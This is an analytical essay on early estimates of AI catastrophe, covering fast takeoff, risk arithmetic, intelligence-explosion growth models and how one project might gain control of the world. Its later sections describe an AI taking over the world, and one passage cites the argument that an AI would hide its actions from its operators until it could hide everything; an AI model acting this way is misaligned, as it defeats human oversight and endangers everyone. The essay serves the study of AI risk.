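# Fast takeoff and the single first attempt in early estimates of AI catastrophe

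## What early writers on AI risk claimed, and how they treated arrival dates

Between about 2005 and 2014, a small group of researchers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could well end in human extinction or some other loss from which humanity would never recover. AI was weak at the time, and the researchers either left open when it would reach human level or placed that decades away. A common explanation for why they worried so much about something so distant is that they expected AI to advance very quickly from human level to far beyond it. On this view, the outcome would depend on a single attempt to get that transition right, whenever it came.

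Two institutions produced most of this writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (often shortened to SIAI), in 2000 to build a superhuman AI. He soon came to see such a machine as a danger and turned the institute towards that problem, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of his latest book. In December 2012 the institute handed its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to give up the word "Singularity". The following month MIRI (2013) announced its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. The two groups shared ideas and sometimes wrote papers together.

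Their argument rests on a few terms. *Human-level AI* is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, including science and engineering. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the fullest statement of the case, defines a *superintelligence* as any intellect that greatly outperforms people in practically every field, so a chess program does not qualify, however strong. *Takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, too short a time for people to respond; early MIRI writers said "hard takeoff". The mechanism they had in mind was an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

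*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" and Bostrom "the control problem" for much the same task. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe given that people build human-level AI. The probability of catastrophe by a certain year also depends on how likely people are to have built it by then. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 40% chance of promptly leading to catastrophe if it arrives. Their conditional risk is 40%, and their risk by 2050 is 20%.

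### A case without a date

Bostrom wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough in AI was near, or that anyone could predict precisely when one might occur. He thought it "somewhat likely" that one would happen sometime this century, but added that nobody knew for sure. The first two chapters touch on timing, and most of the rest of the book is about what happens after such a breakthrough.

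Bostrom was, if anything, less inclined to expect AI soon than the experts whose opinions he reported. The median respondent in the surveys he cited gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075. Bostrom thought this gave too little probability to later dates, and even a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2100 seemed too low to him. Yet he expected more extreme consequences than the respondents did. He thought superintelligence more likely to follow soon after human-level AI, and he judged an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. He therefore combined later dates with higher stakes, but this is only one writer's view, and he did not say how likely the good extremes were relative to the bad.

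Bostrom's argument for catastrophe, in the eighth chapter, starts once a superintelligence exists. The first such system might gain a lead large enough to take control of the world. High intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and a system that cares only about computing the digits of pi would be much easier to build than one that values human welfare. Almost any goal would give the system reason to gather resources and remove threats, and humans are both a possible threat and a source of usable atoms. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, was a plausible default outcome. The argument is the same whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2130. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal map of the central argument, Betz (2017) also stated the thesis conditionally: catastrophe is a plausible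 default *if* an intelligence explosion occurs, and the explosion is "a serious possibility".

MIRI's staff separated the date from the danger still more openly. In a joint abstract, Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, had ventured only that people may create broadly human-level AI this century and that an explosion may come shortly after. A year later Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and Anna Salamon published a survey of the evidence under nearly the same title. They defended three claims:

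1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit.

Only the claim about human-level AI includes a date, and that date is approximate. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2250 instead can still accept the other two claims as written. The date gives readers a reason to care now, since few would give money or a career to a problem that might be three centuries off.

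These writers avoided naming a year partly because earlier predictions had such a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a joint paper from the two institutes, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their forecasts looked no different from those of laypeople or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. The most common guess, among experts and laypeople alike, was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky gave the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know and probably cannot. He and Nate Soares still decline to give a date in the online supplement to their 2025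 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first would be ready in six years.

These writers still thought timing mattered. Muehlhauser regarded a distant arrival as a serious objection, though more to MIRI's plans than to its fears. *Can we know what to do about AI?*, the introduction to a research project for MIRI, reports that he asked for the strongest possible version of the objection that, even if AI is somewhat likely in the second half of the century, no one could know so far ahead what to do about it. Bostrom opened his book with a fable in which a flock of sparrows sets out to find an owl chick to raise as a helper. Two or three birds stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and they fear that the flock will return with an egg before they have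 the answer. A longer search would reduce the danger by giving them more time.

### Tallinn, Karnofsky and Amodei in 2011

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a revealing early record of someone putting numbers on these beliefs. It contains an edited transcript of a phone call and six weeks of emails. In the call, on 10 May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, discussed whether the institute's work had any value. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, joined them.

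Karnofsky first asked what useful research the institute had produced. Tallinn admitted that he knew little of its output and valued it mainly for having pointed out the problem. He hoped for safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared this to trying to design Facebook before anyone had the internet, or even the computer. Tallinn replied that he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, so he was not weighing an ordinary technology project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was the usual name for AI at or above human level.) He compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even when it is a poor time for research because the alternative is to do nothing.

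On the hard takeoff, Karnofsky expected people working with computers to outdo people without them long before computers alone outdid everyone, in the study of intelligence as much as anywhere. Such teams would have far better tools, which would make whatever the institute had worked out by hand moot. Tallinn accepted that this could happen, but said that even allowing for it, he put the probability of a hard takeoff this century in double digits. He proposed that they spend a day going through the evidence behind their estimates.

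The probability of death from an AI disaster has no deadline, but the probability of a hard takeoff is for one happening by 2100. The second figure therefore already accounts for the chance that nobody builds human-level AI by then, so Tallinn's probability of a hard takeoff *given* human-level AI this century must have been at least as high. "Double digits" is also a wide range, since it covers both 10% and 90%.

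Amodei had deeper doubts. He thought that Google or Facebook might, within a few years, change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is. When Tallinn said that to him the work was like trying to defuse a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look nothing like the one they imagined, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. He thought the most likely possibility was that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were concepts too vague to apply to whatever actually happened. Karnofsky was willing to assume there was a bomb. But he said that nobody in the conversation knew anything about bombs, that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way, and that people so ignorant would not help the squad by thinking up suggestions for it. Tallinn answered that intelligence had plainly proved explosive already, given what humans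 had done to the planet in a hundred thousand years. He thought the burden of proof lay with those who called the work useless.

Tallinn also said that all forms of hard takeoff were dangerous "because they are one-way transitions that we can't course-correct nor reverse". Karnofsky noticed that on the phone Tallinn had talked instead about people having no time to react. Tallinn replied by email that he had only been trying to be more precise, and he offered a sentence that joined the two ideas. They are not quite the same, because the speed of a change does not determine whether it can be undone.

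Most of the emails concern a machine that Karnofsky called the Google Maps AGI. It would take in data, predict the results of possible actions and report the best one, much as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He thought such a machine might well appear overnight, just as computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost as soon as they were programmed to do it. He thought it would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy owner, but it would not act on its own, so research on making AI friendly would have little bearing on it. Tallinn thought the arrangement unstable. It would take only a trivial program to repeatedly query the machine for the best way to reach some goal, such as stripping the atmosphere of oxygen, and carry out the answers. The developers would also be tempted to ask the machine how to improve its own code, which would bring back the classic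 intelligence explosion.

Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades and argued against waiting for an irreversible event of that size. Karnofsky said the estimate was not unreasonable and that he didn't think it was a key point of disagreement. He had meant "far in the future" more in terms of technology than years. He expected many revolutionary but narrow AI systems to come first, even if AGI took less than twenty years. In his last email, he said that narrow AI would most likely make the institute's work moot, and that another very strong possibility was that they had "the whole framework wrong".

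Karnofsky and Tallinn had roughly the same view of when AI would arrive but disagreed about nearly everything that followed from it. They differed on what sort of system would come first and whether earlier systems would help people prepare for it. Speed was not what divided them, since Karnofsky could imagine a superhuman machine arriving overnight without posing the kind of danger MIRI had in mind. Their disagreement despite similar dates is good evidence against the idea that a belief in imminent AI produced Tallinn's alarm, but weaker evidence about MIRI, since Tallinn spoke for himself.

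### Few published numbers

MIRI and Bostrom published few probabilities of catastrophe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote instead that the control problem "looks quite difficult", that it "looks like we will only get one chance", and that catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome". He insisted that he had placed every "might" and "probably" with care, but careful readers could still take "plausible default" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The "high early estimates" are therefore partly reconstructed from prose, and hindsight can easily inflate them. Collier, summing up MIRI's writings of 2005 to 2008, describes a superintelligence that will "inevitably" want to kill everyone. Yet in 2013 Yudkowsky added a footnote to his own description of a hard takeoff, saying that it is not necessarily a bad thing. He wrote that whether it turns out well depends strictly on the AI's goals, which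 may depend on whether the programmers have solved the problem of Friendly AI.

That footnote does not fit well with the common explanation. Collier gives a version of the explanation herself. She argues that without some radical discontinuity, people would have more than one shot at alignment, and the case for certain doom would be very hard to believe. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. If he is right, the early estimates may have rested mostly on the difficulty of alignment, with speed only making a hard problem harder. On the sparrows' worry, the danger depends on how many years of work come before the egg. This leaves open whether the expected speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, or the arrival date set the level of the early estimates.

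## When a risk estimate does not depend on the arrival date

Speed, difficulty and dates enter an estimate of catastrophe at different places, which are easier to see with the estimate written out as a sum. Let c(t) be the conditional risk if human-level AI first arrives in year t. The risk of catastrophe by some year T is then:

Risk by T = Σ P(arrival in t) × c(t), summed over every year t up to T

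The total risk by 2100 is the sum, over each year, of the chance that AI arrives in that year multiplied by the chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe. This assumes that catastrophe follows promptly. If it took decades, an AI built in 2095 could cause a catastrophe after 2100, which would not count toward the total.

If c(t) is the same number c in every year, the sum simplifies:

Risk by T = c × P(arrival by T)

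Suppose two people both put c, the chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, at 40%. One gives a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100, and the other gives 60%. Their estimates of the risk by 2100 are then 36% and 24%. These differ only because the two people disagree about when AI will arrive, not about how dangerous it is. Unlike the risk by 2100, c does not depend on the arrival date.

For most dangers, a risk estimate depends on the period it covers. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, explains a distinction that Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it, so an estimate is meaningless without a period. People face a step risk when they make a particular transition, whenever that happens. AI is the entry's clearest example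 of a step risk.

### One belief, two numbers

The survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about arrival dates and risk separately. A short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 received 170 replies. It first asked by what year machines able to do most human jobs would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. It then asked respondents to assume that such machines "will at some point exist" and to judge how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. On average, respondents gave "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" a probability of 18%. This estimate is not tied to a date, because the second question did not specify when the machines would arrive. Even the 28 respondents who thought the chance of such machines would never reach 90% could answer the second question on the same terms as everyone else.

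Many later estimates have a deadline, and they look lower as a result. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. The first was a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI by then. Multiplying all six gave about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. Without the first premise, his original numbers give about 8%. He noted that the figures were "for 2070 in particular" and that using later dates, or assuming that the systems exist, would raise them. The 8% still partly depends on the date, because the catastrophe also has to happen by 2070.

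Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used a shorter version of the same argument and gave quick odds of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The 85% is for feasibility by 2070. Removing that premise raises Soares's estimate to about 90% and Carlsmith's to 8%, so dates account for little of the gap between them.

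In other cases dates matter much more. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the risk from losing control of AI at 15%, given that people develop human-level AI by 2070. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, in a summary of a forecasting tournament held the same year, list the Future Fund's estimate as 5.8% by 2070. The two numbers are consistent, since 5.8% is 15% multiplied by a 39% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2070. A reader who saw them separately could easily mistake them for two people's opinions.

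The tournament shows that a deadline can widen a disagreement about risk. Its participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Among those who also answered a follow-up survey, the median expert had given a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.225%, a ratio of about nine to one. When the organisers asked both groups to assume human-level AI by 2070, the figures rose to 6% and 1%. When they also moved the deadline to 2200, the figures were 7% and 3%, a ratio of little more than two to one. Some of that narrowing may be due to wording, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause.

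Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), announcing an essay contest for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoided the confusion by asking separately about the chance of human-level AI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe given human-level AI by 2070. The "by 2070" condition still affects the second estimate unless c(t) is the same every year.

### When preparation lowers the risk

Suppose that safety research done before arrival makes catastrophe less likely. A simple way to write this down is

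c(t) = 0.8 × exp(−0.02t)

where t is now the number of years from today until arrival. The numbers are again only illustrations. The risk would be 80% if AI arrived today, and each year of preparation removes about 2% of whatever risk is left. Arrival after 20 years gives a risk of about 54%, and arrival after 50 years about 29%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a curve of this form to ask how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used a straight line instead. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point, though he called both numbers very uncertain. The two shapes barely differ in the first year,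 since 2% of 50% is also one point. After fifty years, McAleese's line has reached zero, while a curve that started at the same place and lost 2% of the remaining risk each year would still be at 18%. The straight line assumes that the last part of the problem is as easy as the first, and early progress could not have shown whether that is true.

If c(t) slopes, the conditional estimate also depends on when AI is expected to arrive. Two people could both accept the curve that starts at 80% but expect different arrival dates. One gives an 80% chance to arrival in 20 years and a 20% chance to arrival in 50 years, and the other reverses these probabilities. Given that human-level AI arrives at some point, the first should put the risk at 49% and the second at 34%. These estimates differ by 15 points even though both people agree about the danger at every date and are certain that AI will come.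 This is because each estimate is an average of c(t), weighted by when that person expects AI to arrive. A conditional estimate is therefore independent of dates only if the curve is flat or nearly flat.

Soares's risk estimate did depend on the arrival date. He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect". When Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if human-level AI came after 2070, Soares replied that the odds would be much better. This counts against the idea that people at MIRI thought the date made no difference, although his comments date from 2021 or later. He also gave no figure, and odds much better than a one-in-ten chance of survival could still be quite bad.

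His answer can also be read in two ways. Extra decades might help because people would use them to work on alignment. But a world in which AI has still not arrived by 2070 is probably one where AI was harder to build or people built it by another method, and that could change the risk even if nobody used the time well. A curve of c(t) combines these effects. The fall from 54% to 29% in the example is the effect of thirty more years of preparation only if everything else about the arrival stays the same.

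### What it means for fast takeoff to do the work

The same approach can separate the speed of takeoff from the difficulty of alignment. Assume for simplicity that every takeoff is either fast or gradual. Let p be the probability that it is fast, h the risk of catastrophe if it is fast, and g the risk if it is gradual. Then

c = p·h + (1 − p)·g

or, rearranged,

c = g + p·(h − g)

In the second version, g is the risk that would remain if everyone knew takeoff would be gradual, and p·(h − g) is the risk that the possibility of a fast takeoff adds. If one's estimate of p changes, c changes by that amount times h − g. The table shows this with made-up values, with h fixed at 0.7.

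| Risk if takeoff is gradual (g) | c when p = 0.8 | c when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% |

Someone in the top row who stops expecting a fast takeoff loses most of their reason to worry, while the same change of mind lowers the risk estimate in the bottom row by only six points. Both people would have said that a fast takeoff was likely and would probably end badly. They differ only over what happens if takeoff is gradual.

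Engineers use the same calculation to identify which parts of a system matter most to its safety. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand call this Birnbaum's measure, which is the probability of the accident when a given component has failed, minus the probability when it hasn't. It is also the rate at which the overall risk changes as that component becomes more likely to fail. Here the "component failure" is a fast takeoff and the measure is h − g.

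A large h − g means that a fast takeoff would raise the risk a lot, but it may contribute little to the overall estimate if p is small. With p = 0.05, h = 0.9 and g = 0.1, h − g is 0.8, yet c is only 14%, and the chance of a fast takeoff contributes just four points of that. An estimate depends mainly on the premise of a fast takeoff when p·(h − g) makes up most of c. In the top row of the table, with p at 0.8, it makes up 48 points out of 58. In the bottom row it makes up 8 out of 68.

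The common explanation for the early estimates therefore requires g to be low as well as p and h to be high. Evidence for g is much harder to find, because people who expected a fast takeoff had little reason to say how worried they would be without one. Arguments that a fast takeoff is likely, or that it would be deadly, do not determine g, and neither do Tallinn's two double-digit figures from 2011, for a hard takeoff this century and for death from an AI disaster.

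The survey by Müller and Bostrom asked about both speed and catastrophe, but its results don't show whether respondents' risk estimates depended on a fast takeoff. On average, respondents gave a 19% probability that superintelligence would follow within two years of machines able to do most human jobs, and an 18% probability of existential catastrophe. Two years is a much looser standard than Bostrom's minutes to days, but even if it counts as fast, the figures fit two different views. As a group, respondents could have thought a fast takeoff about 95% likely to end in catastrophe and a gradual one perfectly safe, since 95% of 19% is 18%, or they could have put the risk at 18% either way. To distinguish these views, the survey would have needed to ask about the probability of catastrophe given a slow takeoff.

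Calling AI a step risk does not determine the value of h − g either. The EA Forum entry notes that the risk of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition lasts, so anyone who puts h above g needs another reason. Carlsmith gave the usual reason, which is that people have less time to learn from failures and correct them when capabilities rise quickly. But he did not consider a sudden takeoff essential to the case for concern. The size of g is still disputed.

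The difficulty of alignment affects both h and g. Someone who thinks that nobody could align a superintelligence, however long the transition took, will put both close to 1, and then p hardly affects the risk estimate. Yudkowsky replied to Collier that his own arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, which in effect means that his g is not far below his h.

### Where the test can mislead

The test changes only p, but people who change their minds rarely revise just one belief. Someone who comes to doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself will probably lower p, but may also expect human-level AI to arrive later and the first superintelligence to be less overwhelming, which lowers h. Their estimate could then fall a lot even if h − g was initially small.

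All three quantities may also vary with the date, so c(t) can rise even while research is going well. This could happen if computing power kept getting cheaper while people still lacked the key ideas for human-level AI. Once they found those ideas, they would have a large stock of spare hardware to run the AI on, known as a hardware overhang. Bostrom lists such overhangs among the ways a delay might backfire, by making the eventual transition "more explosive". McAleese worried more that cheap hardware would let many groups build a superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team.

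In an invented example, p is 0.3, h is 0.7 and g is 0.1 at an early date, so c is 28%. Thirty years later, research has lowered h to 0.6, but spare hardware has raised p to 0.6. The later arrival is more dangerous despite the preparation, with c at 40%.

A conditional risk that is high and the same at every date does not show that its holder expects a fast takeoff. In Bostrom's model, the curve is flat when safety research makes negligible progress, and if the starting risk is also extremely high, it is best never to launch. Someone could believe this whatever speed of takeoff they expect. Suppose one person sets p at 0.95, h at 0.95 and g at 0.05 for every year, because they think takeoff will happen too fast for people's preparations to work. Another thinks alignment is nearly hopeless and sets p at 0.1, h at 0.92 and g at 0.9 for every year. Both get a conditional risk of about 90% at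 every date. If both became certain that takeoff would be gradual, the first person's estimate would drop to 5% and the second's would stay at 90%.

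## How an intelligence explosion was expected to give one project control

The case for a high p, the probability that takeoff is fast, begins with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

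Good had written about the idea several years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He thought the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The Singularity Institute adopted his phrase and shared his concern. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

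Good's argument leaves open how big each improvement is, how long it takes, and who would own the machines. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the improvements would never stop, but together they would add only twice as much as the first. They could also take centuries. For one project to gain control of the world, growth has to be fast compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. Bostrom discussed the growth in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* and the gap in the fifth.

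### Design effort and difficulty

Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is "optimization power", the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Nobody knows how to measure any of these quantities, so Bostrom called the equation merely qualitative. It still shows that progress can speed up either when more effort goes in or when the work gets easier.

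The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. After that point, as the system becomes smarter, it also becomes better at improving itself further.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the system supplies all the effort and that O equals I. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

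dI/dt = I / k, which gives I = I₀ × exp(t/k)

where I₀ is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69k, however far the system has come.

Now suppose that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that R = 1/I. Then

dI/dt = I², which gives I = I₀ / (1 − I₀t)

As t approaches 1/I₀, the denominator approaches zero, and intelligence passes every finite level before that moment. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Bostrom noted that the assumptions would fail as the system neared the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

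He also gave a numerical example in which human effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power per dollar) combined with better software. Recalcitrance falls as in the second case, and people keep contributing after the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover then takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold rise takes a little under 18 months, and the curve goes to infinity at 18 months.

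Infinite growth does not imply a fast takeoff. The system in this example needs about a year and a half after the crossover to improve a thousandfold, which is far too long to count as fast in Bostrom's sense. Exponential growth could be much quicker, even though it never becomes infinite. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios if the improvements came from software. A thousandfold rise takes only about ten doublings, so it would then be over in minutes.

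### Which speed Bostrom thought likely

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how much people could do during them. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, people could try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, lasting months or years, they could apply existing institutions to the problem but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, lasting minutes to days, almost everything would depend on preparations already made.

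He admitted that a slow takeoff looks the most natural. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took between decades and millennia, and a transformation of that size in days or months has no precedent "outside myth and religion". But he thought the effort put into improving a system would rise during a takeoff, because a promising system would attract researchers and money even before it could do much of the work itself. He also saw several ways that a system might become easier to improve at about the human level.

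One reason to expect a fast takeoff was that a single missing insight might hold everyone up. When someone finally found it, the system could jump from below human level to far above it. Another reason, which Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, was that people overestimate the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one. It may be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and either of them, so an AI could cross it in a month. Third, a system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Finally, the owners of a program that ran on one PC could scale it up by a factor of thousands by spending a million dollars on more computers.

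Bostrom also gave reasons to doubt a fast takeoff. The first human-level AI might already need an expensive supercomputer, Moore's law might have ended by then, and nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software. He concluded that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely" but that he could not exclude a slow one.

The common explanation requires a stronger claim than this. Bostrom grouped fast and moderate takeoffs together and gave no separate probability for one lasting minutes to days. Someone who put 15% on a fast takeoff and 60% on a moderate one could have written the same sentence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) was similarly cautious. It found no useful lower limit on the time an AI might need to reach a superhuman level, so dominance within days or weeks remained plausible. This supports setting p above zero but gives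 little reason to set it as high as 0.8.

### Whether progress would stay in one place

Yudkowsky was more confident. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he framed the central question as one of return on investment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains for the intelligence it puts into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In their pile of uranium and graphite, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction would have died out if that number had been below 1. Instead, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had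 been enough to produce the same 1.0006 average, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed therefore depended on how soon new neutrons came out as well as how many there were. Yudkowsky added that he wasn't arguing from analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

He then described three possibilities for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain is so much harder than the last that even machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", one system gets large returns quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for new chip factories.

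Yudkowsky's main evidence for the last of these was human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more selection. People then invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, and Yudkowsky expected its growth to be far steeper than humanity's. He called his one-line version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the argument is right, it is much weaker evidence about whether a takeoff lasts a week or five years than about whether returns collapse.

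The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, objected that progress comes from a great many contributors. Yudkowsky attributed roughly the "combustion" view to him, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the wording. On that view, no single AI is likely to matter much compared with an economy of seven billion people, and most improvements in AI will come from that economy for a long time. Inventing human-level AI does not change this, because one more researcher, even an artificial one, adds only a tiny fraction of the total.

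Hanson expected the world economy to end up doubling every month to every year, which is very fast by historical standards, but he doubted that one project would pull away from the rest. In Bostrom's terms, he thought the rest of the world would still contribute a large share of the effort well into the takeoff. Improvements that come from outside a project are usually available to its rivals too, so everyone speeds up more or less together.

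Yudkowsky's answer depends on an AI being able to keep improving itself within a single project. If it can become much smarter using only its own code and the computers within reach, it doesn't need the rest of the economy until it is already far ahead. But if it needs new chips, new experimental data or other people's discoveries, it has to trade for them, and its rivals can do the same. The evolutionary evidence concerns how hard intelligence is to improve, so it doesn't settle which of these is right. Hanson could accept a high return on research and still expect many firms to share it.

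In 2021, Yudkowsky still expected an abrupt change. In a discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he responded to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, because a slightly worse AI would transform the world before an incredibly powerful one arrived. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

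Yudkowsky agreed that there would be earlier systems with most of the same technology, but denied that they would have most of the impact. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Christiano replied that evolution had not been trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will be trying to make every generation of AI useful. Yudkowsky's examples show that steady technical progress can have sudden effects, but not that it usually does. If the technical progress itself is steady, several projects may reach the threshold at about the same time.

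### From a lead to control

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. To judge whether a project would get one, Bostrom first compared the project's lead with the length of the takeoff.

A six-month lead over the nearest rival is overwhelming if takeoff lasts a week, but may be unimportant if it lasts five years. In the first case, the leading project has a superintelligence about 25 weeks before the rival's system even reaches human level. In the second, the rival's system begins its own takeoff six months into the leader's, and the two then develop side by side for four and a half years.

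Bostrom then pointed out that the gap between projects at the end of takeoff is what matters, and that it can be large even if they take off together. As an arbitrary example, suppose takeoff means a thousandfold rise in capability from the human level, and the rival follows the same path six months behind the leader. The table shows how far the rival has got when the leader finishes.

| Length and shape of takeoff | Leader's level | Rival's level | Ratio |
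|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,000 | Below 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Five years, steady exponential growth | 1,000 | About 500 | 2 to 1 |
| Five years, growth heading for infinity | 1,000 | About 10 | 100 to 1 |

If capability grows steadily, doubling every six months, a project six months ahead always has twice its rival's capability. If growth accelerates because recalcitrance is falling, the leader has only about 1.2 times its rival's capability halfway through and twice as much with six months left, and nearly all of the gap opens at the end. Bostrom's own example was a one-year takeoff in which a system takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would have a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. Bostrom therefore thought one project could gain a decisive advantage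 even if takeoff was not fast.

These ratios don't measure power directly. An AI with twice its rival's capability might win every contest between them or only slightly more than half, and nobody knows what ratio would be enough to take over the world.

To estimate a realistic lead, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The second country trailed the first by one to 60 months. The sample is small, and in several cases the second country had help from spies or published research. Still, leads of months to a few years are longer than any fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If he was right about typical leads, a fast takeoff would almost certainly leave one project far ahead of the others, a slow one would probably leave several projects close together, and a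 moderate one could do either.

Rivals can also shorten a project's lead by copying its work. Bostrom thought this might be harder with AI, since a system made of perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. But he noted that an AI in its early stages might be especially easy to steal, because a thief could carry it off on a portable drive.

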